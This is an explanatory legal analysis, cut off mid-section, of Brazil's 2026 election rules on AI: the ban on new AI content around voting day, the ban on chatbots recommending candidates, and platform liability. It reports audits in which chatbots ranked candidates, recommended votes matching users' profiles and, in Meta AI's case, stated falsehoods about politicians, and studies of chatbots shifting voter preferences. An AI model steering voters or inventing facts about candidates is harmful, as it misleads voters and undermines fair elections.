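The Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro campaigns met Nunes Marques on 13 October and agreed to seek a joint proposal on channels (Jornal de Brasília, *Campanhas de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro vão tentar consenso para canais*, 2026). Three days later, the court set criteria for linking WhatsApp channels to campaigns, after what Jornal de Brasília described as conflicting decisions for the two sides (*TSE define regras sobre canais no WhatsApp em campanhas após decisões conflitantes*, 2026). Channels with ties to a candidacy must be registered, and the court can make a channel unavailable if it repeatedly publishes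 prohibited content (Nery, *Após polêmica com apoiadores de Lula e Flávio, TSE define critérios*, 2026).

These criteria came more than seven months after the statutory deadline for election rules. The court can defend them as an interpretation of the existing duty to register addresses, but the campaigns had planned their channels without them. Registration also works best for campaigns that admit their connection to a channel. If a campaign doesn't, a judge would need evidence such as who holds the administrator accounts, who pays for the content and whether campaign material appears there first. On 22 October, Meio News' *TSE bate recorde e contabiliza mais de 800 ações na reta final* (2026) still described the question of when a channel is tied to a campaign as an impasse.

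The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) rejected a proposal to restrict WhatsApp channels in the 48 hours before the vote, according to Correio do Povo's *WhatsApp vira campo de disputa entre campanhas de Flávio e Lula* (2026). Channels could therefore keep posting up to the runoff, although the separate ban on new AI content had already begun by then.

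## The ban on new AI content around voting day

For about four days around each round of the 2026 election, nobody could publish new AI content that featured a candidate or public figure, even if it was true and labelled. The TSE added this ban in March as paragraph 3-A of Article 9-B, the article on labelling. Campaigns that had lawfully used labelled AI since August had to stop on the Thursday before the vote.

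### The wording, element by element

| Element | Wording of paragraph 3-A (translated) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Act | "publication and republication, even if free of charge", and paid boosting | Covers an unpaid post as well as an advertisement |
| Content | "new synthetic content produced or altered" by AI or equivalent technologies | Lets campaigns leave older posts online |
| Person | "image, voice or statement" of a candidate or public person | Leaves out AI content that uses no such person |
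| Label | "even if labelled" and otherwise in line with the article | Makes disclosure no defence |
| Period | the 72 hours before and 24 hours after "the end of the election" | Ends on the Monday after the vote |

When Nunes Marques presented the rule to the court, he described it as covering AI content that *modifies* a candidate's image, voice or statement, but the text the TSE adopted covers content that *uses* them. It therefore bans a video that places a genuine clip of a candidate in front of an AI-generated sunrise, even though AI has not modified the candidate. TRE-SP, the regional court of São Paulo, went further in its guide and told campaigns that they could not publish *any* new AI content during the period. That would include an AI-generated animated map of bus routes with nobody in it, which the resolution does not forbid.

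The opening sentence of Article 9-B concerns election advertising, but paragraph 3-A does not repeat that term. If the court interprets the paragraph as it interpreted the deepfake ban in September, the paragraph will apply only to advertising, and a newspaper will be allowed to print an AI illustration of both candidates on election morning.

A provider must immediately remove content that breaches the ban, on its own initiative or on a judge's order. The breach can also lead to an investigation for abuse of power. However, the TSE's 2024 text defines that abuse as a breach of Article 9-C, which covers falsehoods and deepfakes, so a judge would probably need more than an AI cartoon posted during the ban to cancel a candidacy.

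### When the ban starts and ends

Polling stations open at 8:00 and close at 17:00, Brasília time. In the Portuguese sentence, both periods are measured from "the end of the election" (*término do pleito*), so the 72 hours seem to run back from the close of polls. O Popular's *Eleições 2026 terão novas regras para uso de inteligência artificial* (2026) counts them that way, while Yuge's *Tribunal Superior Eleitoral aperta regras contra deepfakes e desinformação* (2026) counts them from the opening. Nunes Marques spoke only of 72 hours before the election, which fits either reading.

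| Round | Start, counted from the close | Start, counted from the opening | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Sunday 4 October | Thursday 1 October, 17:00 | Thursday 1 October, 8:00 | Monday 5 October, 17:00 |
| Runoff, Sunday 25 October | Thursday 22 October, 17:00 | Thursday 22 October, 8:00 | Monday 26 October, 17:00 |

Counting from the opening of the polls lengthens the ban from 96 hours to 105, so a campaign could not lawfully post a new labelled AI video of a candidate at noon on Thursday. Counting from the close fits the rule's grammar better, and judges should probably prefer the shorter restriction on speech. A cautious campaign would post its last new AI content by Wednesday night, before the ban starts under either reading.

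The runoff left it unclear when the election ended. On 25 October, Justice Cristiano Zanin of the Supreme Court extended voting until 19:00 at the request of Lula's campaign, which cited reports of voters struggling with public transport. The order applied only to polling sections that were still open at 17:00, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Presidente do TSE afirma que a decisão de prorrogar a votação exigiu medidas extraordinárias*. Gemin (2026) reported in *TSE: 34 mil pessoas votaram após horário previsto* that about 34,000 people voted after the scheduled time, most of them in the first five minutes. That is roughly one in 3,800 of the more than 128 million who turned out.

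Suppose a supporter posted a new AI cartoon of Flávio Bolsonaro at 18:00 on Monday 26 October. The ban had expired an hour earlier if the election ended at 17:00 on Sunday, but had an hour left if it ended at 19:00. The limited scope of Zanin's order supports 17:00, at least for the sections that had already closed. But during the extension the TSE blocked the voting machines' reports from the whole country, so that nobody inside the electoral courts could see results while people were voting, which suggests that a single national election was still under way. Nunes Marques said that no rule authorised an extension, and paragraph 3-A does not deal with one.

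If the 72 hours are counted back from the actual close of voting, extending the vote also delays the start of the ban. A video posted at 18:00 on Thursday 22 October would have been unlawful for three days, then become lawful on Sunday when voting was extended because of bus problems. Judges are unlikely to accept that. It makes more sense to set the start by the scheduled close, since people need to know on Thursday whether they may post, and to let the 72-hour period end at the actual close. The choice made little practical difference, because the ban also covered the 24 hours after the vote and so applied throughout the extra voting on either reading.

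### Whether the cut-off is worth its cost

Nunes Marques told the court that the ban was meant to exclude "unwanted surprises" from the most critical part of the election. A rival has weeks to answer an attack published in August, but only hours if it appears on the Saturday night before the vote. Even a judge who quickly orders it taken down cannot get the correction to everyone who saw it. In June, Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques also defended preventive measures against deepfakes, arguing that generative AI had made the electoral courts' work harder, according to *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético* (Coutinho, 2026).

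Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) presume in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* that the court had an Argentine case in mind. Hours before the 2025 legislative election in the city of Buenos Aires, an AI-generated video showed the former president Mauricio Macri falsely announcing that his ally Silvia Lospennato had withdrawn and urging people to vote for her opponent, Manuel Adorni.

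This example supports the court's worry about timing, but in Brazil a campaign video like that would breach Article 9-C on any day of the campaign. Paragraph 3-A allows faster decisions. Under Article 9-C, a judge has to decide whether a video is realistic enough to be a deepfake or whether its claims are plainly untrue, while paragraph 3-A requires only that the content is new, AI-made and uses a candidate's image. Platform moderators can apply that test too, although they still have to work out whether AI was involved.

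Boselli and colleagues, who work for three Brazilian digital-rights organisations, mainly criticised the new paragraph's overlap with the deepfake ban. They argued that the deepfake ban, read literally, already prohibited this type of content all year. They supposed that the court wanted to stop even lawful, labelled content for a few days as a precaution, but thought the wording left this unclear.

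The objection is weaker now than it was in March, because since 1 September the deepfake ban has applied only to realistic content in election advertising, as Meio News reported. A campaign may therefore publish a labelled, obvious AI caricature of a rival for most of the campaign, but not in the last 72 hours. Paragraph 3-A has always covered still images too, which the deepfake ban does not.

The ban also restricts harmless speech. A candidate may not post an AI-animated childhood photograph on Friday, and a winner may not thank voters with an AI-drawn portrait on Monday morning, after voting has ended. The court did not explain why the ban continues for 24 hours after the election. It may have copied an older rule. In October 2022 the TSE banned paid online election advertising from 48 hours before voting day until 24 hours after it, according to Brasil de Fato, and the advertising resolution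 has included a similar ban since 2024. But people can still post without paying under that ban. A better reason for the extra day is that a fake concession speech could do real damage during the count, especially if the loser refuses to accept the result, as happened in 2026.

Defenders of the ban can reply that campaigns lose very little. They can still post real video, ordinary photographs and text, and they can publish their AI material on the Wednesday before the vote. An exception for harmless content would also require judges to rule on individual videos when they have the least time.

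That is a good argument for restricting the campaigns' own posts. It is weaker for other people's posts, because those who fabricate scandals anonymously were already breaking the law and have little reason to obey another rule. Campaigns posted only a small fraction of the deepfakes that VigIA had found by late September. Platforms can also remove genuine videos by mistake, since automatic AI detectors still have high error rates, as Boselli and colleagues point out. A candidate whose video is taken down on Saturday has little time to get it restored before the vote, just as the victim of a fake has little time to respond.

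South Korea's ban lasts much longer. Article 82-8 of its Public Official Election Act, as adopted in December 2023, bans making or spreading AI-made sound, images and video that are hard to tell from reality for campaigning in the 90 days before an election. Before that period, such content needs a label. Ninety days would cover an entire Brazilian campaign, which lasts 49 days before the first round and 70 before the runoff. The Korean rule is therefore closer to Brazil's permanent deepfake ban, which now also depends on realism, than to paragraph 3-A, which applies for a short period but also covers cartoons.

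### Testing "new" and "public person"

"New" most naturally means content that nobody had published before the 72 hours began. If it covered everything posted during the ban, the word would add nothing. On this reading, a supporter may repost a labelled AI clip from September on the Saturday before the vote, but may not share one made that morning.

Under this reading, a campaign could stockpile AI videos by uploading thirty to a little-watched channel on Wednesday, then repost the best one to millions of followers on Saturday night. The video would technically be old, but nearly everyone who saw it would be seeing it for the first time. That is the kind of surprise the court wanted to exclude, and a judge could treat the Wednesday upload as a sham.

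Editing an old clip raises similar doubts. If the campaign uses AI to add a voice to the September clip, it has altered the content and probably made it new. If an editor trims the clip by hand, the answer may depend on whether ordinary editing software counts as an "equivalent technology".

The ban is harder to justify for an AI-dubbed message. Suppose a candidate for governor records a message on Friday about flooded roads, and the campaign uses AI to dub it into Guarani and clearly labels it. The message is true and useful, but the video is new, AI has altered it and it uses the candidate's image, so the campaign may not publish it as advertising. The ban would not apply if a human interpreter translated the message instead.

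The ban could also cover photographs that a phone camera sharpens with AI, because paragraph 3-A does not repeat the labelling duty's exception for quality adjustments. A judge would almost certainly apply the exception anyway, because otherwise many ordinary photographs of a candidate voting would be illegal.

The resolution does not define "public person" either. The term clearly covers William Bonner, the news presenter in the manipulated Paraíba video that TRE-PB considered. He was not a politician, but the term would add little to "candidate" if it excluded people that famous.

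Lula's son Fábio Luís is a less clear example of a public person. A TARDE reported that in September the TSE ordered Flávio Bolsonaro to delete a deepfake of Fábio Luís. A judge would probably count him as a public person because he already featured in political debate. But if being the target of a campaign video were enough, any private citizen could become a public person by being targeted in one.

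The ban does not seem to cover invented people. In July, the regional court of Alagoas ordered the removal of a post in which an AI-generated "grandmother of the backlands" endorsed the politician JHC (Gullino, 2026, *Justiça Eleitoral barra personagem criada por IA*). By late August, videos of AI-generated voters declaring their choice for president had 7.4 million views on TikTok (Ana Clara Ferreira, 2026, *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok*).

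A new AI video of fictitious people could appear on the eve of the vote without breaching paragraph 3-A, unless it also used a candidate's image, voice or statement. The deepfake ban would still apply to advertising with a realistic character, since it covers fictitious people. Their omission from the stricter rule for the last days is odd, because a crowd of fake voters could well sway more people than a labelled cartoon of Lula.

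### What happened in the two periods

Little public evidence shows how the ban worked. No order citing paragraph 3-A, no count of removals and no documented violation is publicly known for 1–5 October or 22–26 October. Some may well exist, because the TSE alone had more than 800 actions by 22 October, the regional courts handled the state races, and platforms can remove content without a court order.

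On Wednesday 21 October, just before the second period, Nunes Marques suspended 20 posts against Lula. Lula's campaign had complained that members of Congress were sharing deepfakes in a coordinated way, citing 32 profiles with 1.4 million followers. The order covered posts by Flávio Bolsonaro and three federal deputies from his party, and barred all four from posting the messages again, according to Estado de Minas' *Nunes Marques suspende postagens ilegais contra campanha de Lula* (2026).

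The ban on new content began the next day and would have done little about these posts, which were already online. Anyone who reposted them on Saturday could have argued that they were not new. The order closed this loophole for the four politicians.

A July ordinance of the TSE (2026) may lead to better figures. It requires large providers to cover Article 9-B in their compliance plans and to report later the figures they measured during the election. Those figures will help assess the ban only if providers separate the days around the vote from the rest of the campaign. Lupa could also sort VigIA's items by the time of first publication, which would show how many appeared while the ban was in force.

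## Chatbots and the ban on recommending candidates

The rules on labels, deepfakes and the days around the vote deal mainly with published content, but a chatbot answers one voter in private, where no rival can object. In March 2026 the TSE wrote a separate rule that bars companies that run chatbots from recommending candidates or parties (paragraph 1-C of Article 28 of the advertising resolution). Audits found that the main chatbots often declined to pick a candidate but then singled some out in the same answer.

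### The four prohibitions

Paragraph 1-C binds providers that offer AI systems "or equivalent technology". Its four items apply even when the user asks for the forbidden answer.

| Item | What providers may not do |
|---|---|
| I | "Rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise" candidates, campaigns, parties, federations or coalitions |
| II | Give opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone electorally, "directly or indirectly", including through automated answers |
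| III | Create or alter a photograph, video or other audiovisual record that contains sex, nudity or pornography involving a candidate |
| IV | Write election advertising that amounts to political violence against women |

Recommending a vote breaches both items I and II. Item II matters mostly because it also bans indirect favouring, which could cover an answer that names no favourite.

The paragraph has no start or end date, so it has applied since the court published it on 4 March, before Brazil had any candidates. Parties choose candidates at conventions from 20 July and register them by 15 August. Until then, a company could argue that a chatbot comparing would-be presidents is not ranking "candidates". The argument is fairly weak, because praising a would-be president also favours a party, but it matters for the best-known audit, which took place in early July.

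A campaign's own chatbot is presumably allowed to praise its candidate, but paragraph 1-C makes no exception for an AI company that runs it for the campaign.

Boselli and colleagues considered item III especially important because it aims to prevent anyone from making the image. Removing a fake nude later does little to undo the humiliation, and women in politics are disproportionately the targets. They cited the scandal over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced some ten thousand images of undressed women and children in early 2026. Item III also protects men and has no exception for consent or satire. It probably doesn't cover an obvious cartoon of a naked governor, because a drawing is not a photograph or an audiovisual record.

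A judge applying item IV would look to Law 14.192 of 2021, which defines political violence against women as conduct intended to prevent, hinder or restrict their political rights. A chatbot may therefore write an advertisement attacking a woman's record as mayor, but not one telling voters that mothers of small children should stay out of politics. An advertisement that mocks a woman's voice is harder to classify because its purpose is less explicit.

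### Recommending and informing

The resolution does not define "recommend", "suggest" or "prioritise". Applied to ordinary requests, the ban seems to work roughly like this:

| Request | Answer that informs | Answer that probably breaches the ban |
|---|---|---|
| "Who should I vote for?" | Questions for the voter to consider, with no names | A name, or the name that "fits your profile" |
| "Which candidates support a wealth tax?" | Every candidate's documented position | One supporter, praised as the most credible |
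| "List the candidates" | The full list, in a neutral order | The two leaders, with no mention of the rest |
| "Compare these two on health" | The same topics for both, with sources | A verdict on whose plan is better |
| "Ask me 20 questions and find my candidate" | The voter's answers beside each candidate's positions | A score that puts one candidate on top |

A user who asks which candidates support a wealth tax is asking for facts, and a correct answer may contain a single name if only one candidate supports it. The chatbot has not suggested anyone, because the user chose the criterion. If the user instead writes, "I want a wealth tax, so who is my candidate?", a name given in reply is a recommendation, even though the facts are the same and the voter could easily draw the conclusion from them.

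A chatbot can easily list every candidate for president, but more than a thousand people may run for federal deputy in São Paulo. That is too many names to read comfortably on a phone, and any shorter answer prioritises some candidates over others. A chatbot could ask the voter to filter by party, city or position and then show everyone who matches, so that the voter chooses the criterion.

When a chatbot compares candidates, its choice of what to compare might help one of them. On health, for example, Lula had a record as president, while Flávio Bolsonaro was a senator who had never run a government. A chatbot could compare their programmes, or set Lula's record beside Bolsonaro's votes in the Senate.

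Questionnaires that match voters to parties are older than chatbots. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education runs the Wahl-O-Mat, which asks users to respond to policy statements and shows how closely each party agrees with them. If a voter answers 20 questions and agrees with one candidate on 14 and another on 11, the scores are 70% and 55%, which is a ranking. A website can produce this ranking by addition, without AI, although a strict judge might treat the website as "equivalent technology". A chatbot that asks the same questions and does the same sum breaches item I as written. The best defence of treating the two differently is that anyone can check a published formula, while a chatbot may weigh the answers in ways nobody can see.

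### Whether order and selection favour a candidate

A survey by FGV, a Brazilian research and teaching institution, found that chatbots avoided telling users how to vote but named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both (Caparroz, 2026, *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*). According to Caparroz, this order is not a sign of political preference.

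That is probably right, because several neutral rules would also put Lula first. He was the sitting president, he led a Genial/Quaest poll by 39% to 30% in early August, and his party's ballot number, 13, comes before Flávio Bolsonaro's 22. Alphabetical order would have put Flávio first, as would ranking by votes after he won the first round on 4 October.

A workable test of whether a chatbot "prioritises" a candidate is whether its provider orders names by a rule that ignores who the candidates are, such as ballot number or a random draw. If the word meant naming someone first, no chatbot could lawfully mention two candidates. A random draw is the fairest rule across many users, although each user sees only one order. Coming first probably matters little between two men whom nearly every Brazilian knows, but it could matter more among unknown candidates for a state assembly.

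A chatbot could favour a candidate without saying anything false, through the facts it selects and the space it gives them. Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) reproduced an answer in which Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, declined to say whom to vote for and offered a "neutral overview" instead. Its entry on Lula came first and mentioned poverty reduction, Brazil's renewed role abroad and the damage from the *mensalão*, a scandal over payments to members of Congress. A judge can check whether the entry on each rival covers the same kinds of topics, but would find it much harder to decide how much space a corruption scandal deserves next to a poverty programme.

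### The argument about algorithmic interference

Nunes Marques justified the ban to the court in one sentence, saying it was meant to prevent "algorithmic interference" in how people decide their vote. He did not explain why an algorithm's influence is worse than that of a newspaper columnist or a relative.

Boselli and colleagues gave fuller reasons for the ban, writing that chatbots invent plausible falsehoods and can repeat false material from other AI systems. They added that errors and unequal treatment are hard to notice because chatbots' answers are private and personalised. Several civil-society groups had asked the TSE for such a rule, including Artigo 19 and InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre on law and technology.

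Concern about false answers is a better reason to require accuracy than to ban opinions, because a recommendation can rest on correct facts. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2018, in ADI 4451, against the parts of Law 9.504 that barred radio and television stations from spreading opinions for or against candidates, and struck them down. If a broadcaster with a public licence may express opinions, it is not obvious why a chatbot may not. The TSE could answer that everyone hears the same broadcast and can object to it, while a chatbot can favour Lula with one user and Bolsonaro with the next.

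### Experiments on persuasion

A chatbot can change people's political preferences if somebody instructs it to. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in their country, and measured their preferences on a 100-point scale.

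| Election | Participants | Shift among people who leaned the other way |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The shift towards Harris, 3.9 points on a preference scale, was roughly four times the effect that researchers had measured for video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. This does not mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides. The participants had also agreed to talk politics with a model for a study, and heard no opposing campaign during the conversation.

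An ordinary chatbot has no instruction to promote anyone. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter et al., 2024) tested conditions closer to ordinary use. In the study, 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates over five exchanges with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, none of which had been asked to persuade. The Democratic nominee's lead within the group grew from 0.7 to 4.6 points. This result is more troubling for the TSE than Lin's because it can occur without any company intending to favour a candidate. However, the shift is small, equivalent to about 18 people switching sides, and the models are old.

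Lin and colleagues and a much larger British study both found that chatbots persuade people mostly by giving them information. In the British study, *The levers of political persuasion*, published in Science, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. The most persuasive models put many factual claims in their answers, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Tailoring messages to each person made them only slightly more persuasive. The study measured opinions on issues, so it does not show how many votes would change.

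These findings suggest the ban is somewhat misdirected. A list of ten accurate facts in a candidate's favour may persuade more voters than a bare "vote for her", which breaches the rule. The clause on indirect favouring can cover such a list only if a judge recognises the selection as slanted.

The possible effect on a Brazilian election depends on how many people use chatbots this way. Boselli and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Aláfia Lab, a research organisation, in which 9.7% of Brazilians (13.3% of those aged 25 to 34) used chatbots as a source of information. If the same share of voters did so in October 2026, chatbots would have had to switch about 18% of these users from Lula to Bolsonaro to overturn Lula's runoff margin of 3.58 points. Use had probably grown by then. If 30% of voters used chatbots for information, about 6% of them would have had to switch, which is still a large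 effect for a chatbot that had not been instructed to campaign.

### How chatbots answered Brazilian voters

The most detailed public audit is *Boca de IA*, which ITS Rio began in March 2026. The name plays on *boca de urna*, the Brazilian term for canvassing outside polling stations. Its questions include "Who should I vote for?", "Who is the best candidate for health?" and whether the voting machines are reliable.

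The fourth round ran from 2 to 6 July with federal prosecutors. It covered seven chatbots and the races for president and, for the first time, for governor in all 26 states and the Federal District. *IAs violam regra eleitoral em 90% das respostas analisadas* (Alves, 2026) reports that 90% of the answers ranked candidates.

| Chatbot | Governor questions | Presidential questions | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
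| Claude | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Meta AI | 100% | 83% | 97% |
| ChatGPT | 100% | 67% | 94% |
| DeepSeek | 81% | 100% | 85% |
| Gemini | 85% | 67% | 82% |
| Perplexity | 81% | 50% | 76% |

All of these percentages are consistent with each chatbot giving 27 answers on governors and six on the presidency. That would make 231 answers in total, 209 of which ranked candidates. With six presidential answers each, ChatGPT and Perplexity differ by only one answer, so the table is poor evidence of which company did best on the presidential race.

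ITS Rio also defined ranking broadly, to include not only ordered lists but also answers that called someone the favourite, gave one candidate more prominence or mentioned only a few candidates without explaining why. When a user asked for the best candidate for governor of Ceará, Grok avoided a direct recommendation but began by describing Ciro Gomes as the "strongest" in the polls. That may be correct about the polls, but it steers the voter when it opens an answer about who is best.

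ITS Rio's website lists six presidential questions, one of which asks only who the candidates are. If the July round used the same six, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok "ranked" candidates even when the user wanted only a list. The 90% figure therefore measures unequal treatment, and the share of answers that told someone how to vote must be much lower.

Some answers in the same round plainly complied with the ban. Asked about Pernambuco, DeepSeek named nobody and suggested comparing proposals, records in office, alliances and priorities. When a user asked whom to choose for president, ChatGPT gave criteria instead of ranking names, for the first time since March. The ban on recommendations does not address invented facts, which Terra reports were more common in answers about governors' races than about the presidency, especially in the North and Northeast.

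Ekō, an international group that campaigns for corporate accountability, got more direct advice from chatbots by using voter profiles. Between 24 June and 1 July, its researchers created three profiles with different political leanings and put the same 25 questions to ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI. In most cases the chatbots recommended a vote that matched the profile, according to Diário da Região's *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026). Grok recommended Lula to the progressive user but answered the conservative one that voting for him "makes no sense" for such a profile.

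This breaches items I and II on any reading, but it is a mild form of interference because the chatbot mostly reflected the user's own politics. Diário da Região was, reasonably, more worried about the errors. Meta AI generated false statements that Jair Bolsonaro had been neither convicted nor jailed, and that a congressional inquiry had confirmed payments between Flávio Bolsonaro and the banker Daniel Vorcaro. The inquiry had closed months before their relationship became public. Lopes (2026) reported in *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* that a separate test by Correio Braziliense found differences between platforms.

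Chatbots may also recommend a candidate later in a longer conversation after refusing at first. A single-question test cannot detect this. Panho (2026), in *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor*, described a study of 1,679 conversations with Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Google's AI Mode and Grok. The conversations contained 18,360 answers, an average of 11 each, and the study found that the tools suggested candidates.

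On 2 September, the TSE's unit against disinformation had given electoral prosecutors a much more favourable assessment, telling them that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when users asked them to recommend candidates, according to The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters, then pick one* (2026). Citing a new study of eight chatbots, the newsletter criticized the court's assessment as too generous and noted that certain prompts can get a chatbot to endorse a candidate.

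The unit's assessment and ITS Rio's 90% may reflect different definitions of "recommend". Chatbots often complied if it means naming a choice in reply to a direct question, as FGV also found, but they hardly ever did if the ban covers emphasis and omission. The companies may also have changed their products between July and September. Ekō's profiles are the hardest evidence to reconcile with the unit's praise, because there the chatbots did name a choice.

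Mori (2026), in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*, reported that InternetLab's survey found generative AI tools had reinforced distrust of the electoral system. The Brazilian Report wrote that chatbots got most election facts right but cast doubt on the voting machines. The two articles appeared four days apart and may describe the same research, so they may not be independent evidence.

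In August, *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* (Nascimento, 2026) argued that Brazil had the ban but lacked public tests of whether chatbots obeyed it. ITS Rio's archive partly fills this gap by collecting chatbots' answers daily with a documented method, and researchers, journalists and public bodies can request access. But the answers come through the companies' programming interfaces, which may lack instructions or filters that the companies add to their consumer apps. A test that the TSE could rely on would need to use the apps that voters use.

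### The companies' own policies

The companies' worldwide policies partly overlap with paragraph 1-C, but none matches it. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid people to use its products for political campaigning or election interference, but a voter who asks ChatGPT for advice is not campaigning. The Brazilian rule restricts OpenAI itself rather than its users.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) sets out the company's aim that Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions and lean towards balanced information. In July, Claude refused to choose a candidate and then gave an overview of the main ones, which fits that policy quite well. ITS Rio counted every one of these answers as a ranking. A company can therefore follow a sensible policy of neutrality and still break the Brazilian rule if it is read strictly.

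Google announced in March 2024 that it was restricting which election questions Gemini would answer. If that restriction still applied in July 2026, it did not stop Gemini from ranking candidates in about 27 of its 33 answers. Refusing all election questions would satisfy paragraph 1-C more reliably, but it would also deny voters the list of candidates.

By early August the TSE had signed an agreement with an AI company to prevent the cloning of candidates' voices, according to a headline on Terra. The agreement deals with a different risk from voting advice.

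### Objections to the ban

The ban may deprive voters of useful help, and those who know least about politics may lose the most. Someone who works two jobs may not have time to read six programmes and may want a tool that narrows the field. A company worried about "indirect" favouring may also refuse lawful requests, such as the wealth-tax question. DeepSeek's answer on Pernambuco partly addresses this concern, because it helped the voter decide how to choose, but it left all of the research to the voter.

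The wording is also vague, which allowed the TSE's own staff and a research institute working with federal prosecutors to judge chatbots very differently. The court could reduce the uncertainty by giving a few examples. It could say that a complete list of candidates in ballot order is lawful, or that a chatbot may report a poll if it gives the date and every candidate's figure. Defenders of broad wording can argue that a precise list of banned phrases would be easy to evade, since a chatbot barred only from writing "vote for" could write "the obvious choice is" instead.

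In Courthouse News, João Victor Archegas worried that companies might have to restructure their models. That looks too pessimistic for direct questions, since ChatGPT and DeepSeek could answer them with criteria alone in July. Providers can often achieve this by giving instructions to an existing model. Removing subtle slant from the selection of facts takes much more work and might well require retraining.

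In practice, the rule cannot reach models that people download and run on their own computers, such as those released by Meta and DeepSeek. When a voter asks such a model for a recommendation, no provider handles the question or can filter the reply. Publishing the model's files probably doesn't make the developer responsible for every private copy, because paragraph 1-C applies to providers of internet applications. Few voters are likely to run their own model, so the gap is small for now. But anyone who puts a downloaded model on a public website for voters is offering an AI system through an internet application, and has the same duty as OpenAI not to recommend a candidate.

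## What platforms must remove and when they are liable

The ban on recommending candidates applies to what an AI company's own software writes. On social networks, users write the posts, and Brazilian law has long been more lenient with the company that hosts a post than with its author. The TSE's rules on AI content are stricter. They can make a platform liable for an unlabelled AI video that nobody paid to promote, while for many paid election advertisements the platform can still wait for a court order.

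### The general rule and the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling

Brazil's general internet law is the Marco Civil da Internet, Law 12.965 of 2014. Its Article 19 normally made a provider liable for damage from a user's post only if the provider disobeyed a specific court order to remove it. Congress set this limit to protect free expression, because companies that are liable for their users' posts tend to delete anything that might be illegal.

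On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court held Article 19 partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. The vote, in two cases involving Facebook and Google, was eight to three. Nunes Marques and Mendonça, who now lead the TSE, were two of the three dissenters. The technical note by Boselli and colleagues compares the ruling with the election rules:

| Content | General rule since June 2025 | Election rules in 2026 |
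|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlawful post | Liable after ignoring a notice from the person affected | Depends on whether the post is on the TSE's list of risk cases |
| Defamation and insult | Liable only after disobeying a court order | No separate liability rule |
| Copies of content a court has already condemned | Must remove identical copies after a notice | Must remove "substantially equivalent" copies once aware of the decision |
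| Paid content | Presumed liable, unless the company proves it acted diligently and in reasonable time | Liable only after disobeying a court order, with four exceptions |
| Very serious crimes, such as attempted coups | Liable for a systemic failure to prevent or remove them | Liable for individual items on the TSE's list |

The Supreme Court made an exception for election law and for rules issued by the TSE, so the new general regime does not automatically apply to campaigns. Article 57-B of Law 9.504 contains a version of the old rule, under which a company that sells boosting is liable for boosted content only after it disobeys a specific court order. A platform therefore has more protection when it is paid to promote an unlawful attack on a candidate than when it is paid to promote a fake medicine.

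Boselli and colleagues think that the Supreme Court's reasons for limiting Article 19 apply equally to Article 57-B. Their argument is persuasive, because platforms review and profit from both electoral and other advertisements. But the TSE cannot repeal a statute, and the Supreme Court chose not to change election law.

The exception also helps the TSE defend its stricter rules. Before 2025, a resolution that made companies liable without a court order seemed to contradict Article 19. The Supreme Court has since recognised that the TSE's rules may differ from the general regime. Critics can still argue that the exception protects only rules that the TSE had the power to make.

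### Joint liability under Article 9-E

Article 9-E, which the TSE wrote in 2024 and extended in 2026, makes providers "jointly liable, civilly and administratively" if they fail to take down certain content and accounts immediately during the election period. Joint liability means that a victim can claim full compensation from the platform as well as from the author. The article now lists seven risk cases:

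- antidemocratic conduct and information;
- plainly untrue or gravely decontextualised claims that affect the integrity of the electoral process;
- serious threats of violence against electoral judges, prosecutors, their staff or court buildings;
- hate speech, including racism, homophobia and Nazi ideology;
- AI content that breaches the labelling rules or any of the resolution's bans;
- copies of content that an electoral court has already ordered down;
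- political violence against women.

Until 2026 the item on AI covered only missing labels. It now also covers deepfakes and new AI content around voting day, so platforms have to apply definitions that judges disagree on. Moderators must decide immediately when a video is reported, whereas the TSE took about a month to decide a similar case involving an AI-generated Jair Bolsonaro, and three of its seven justices disagreed with the result.

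The article does not specify when the duty to act "immediately" begins. Suppose a user posts an unlabelled deepfake of a candidate at 9:00, the candidate reports it at noon, a judge orders its removal at 18:00 and the platform removes it at 19:00. The platform was ten hours late if the duty began with the post, seven if it began with the report and one if it began with the order. Boselli and colleagues asked the TSE in March to clarify when the duty begins.

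The text gives conflicting clues about whether removal requires a court order. The item on copies requires removal "independently of a new specific court order", which, according to the note, could imply that the other items do need an order. But the same article requires providers to give candidates and parties a special tool for reporting breaches, which would be of little use if providers could wait for a judge. The TSE's July ordinance on compliance plans also refers to duties to remove "content and accounts" without a prior court order. That passage does not cite Article 9-E, but it uses almost the same words.

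The most sensible reading is that the duty begins when the provider learns of the content, usually from a report. Platforms would have to check everything before publication if the duty began when content was posted, and the duty would add little to the old law if it began only with a court order.

Only candidates, parties, federations and coalitions are entitled to the special reporting tool. Lula's son Fábio Luís, the target of a deepfake in September, was not a candidate, so he would have had to report it through the ordinary channel or ask his father's campaign to report it.

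### Paid content that platforms must remove without an order

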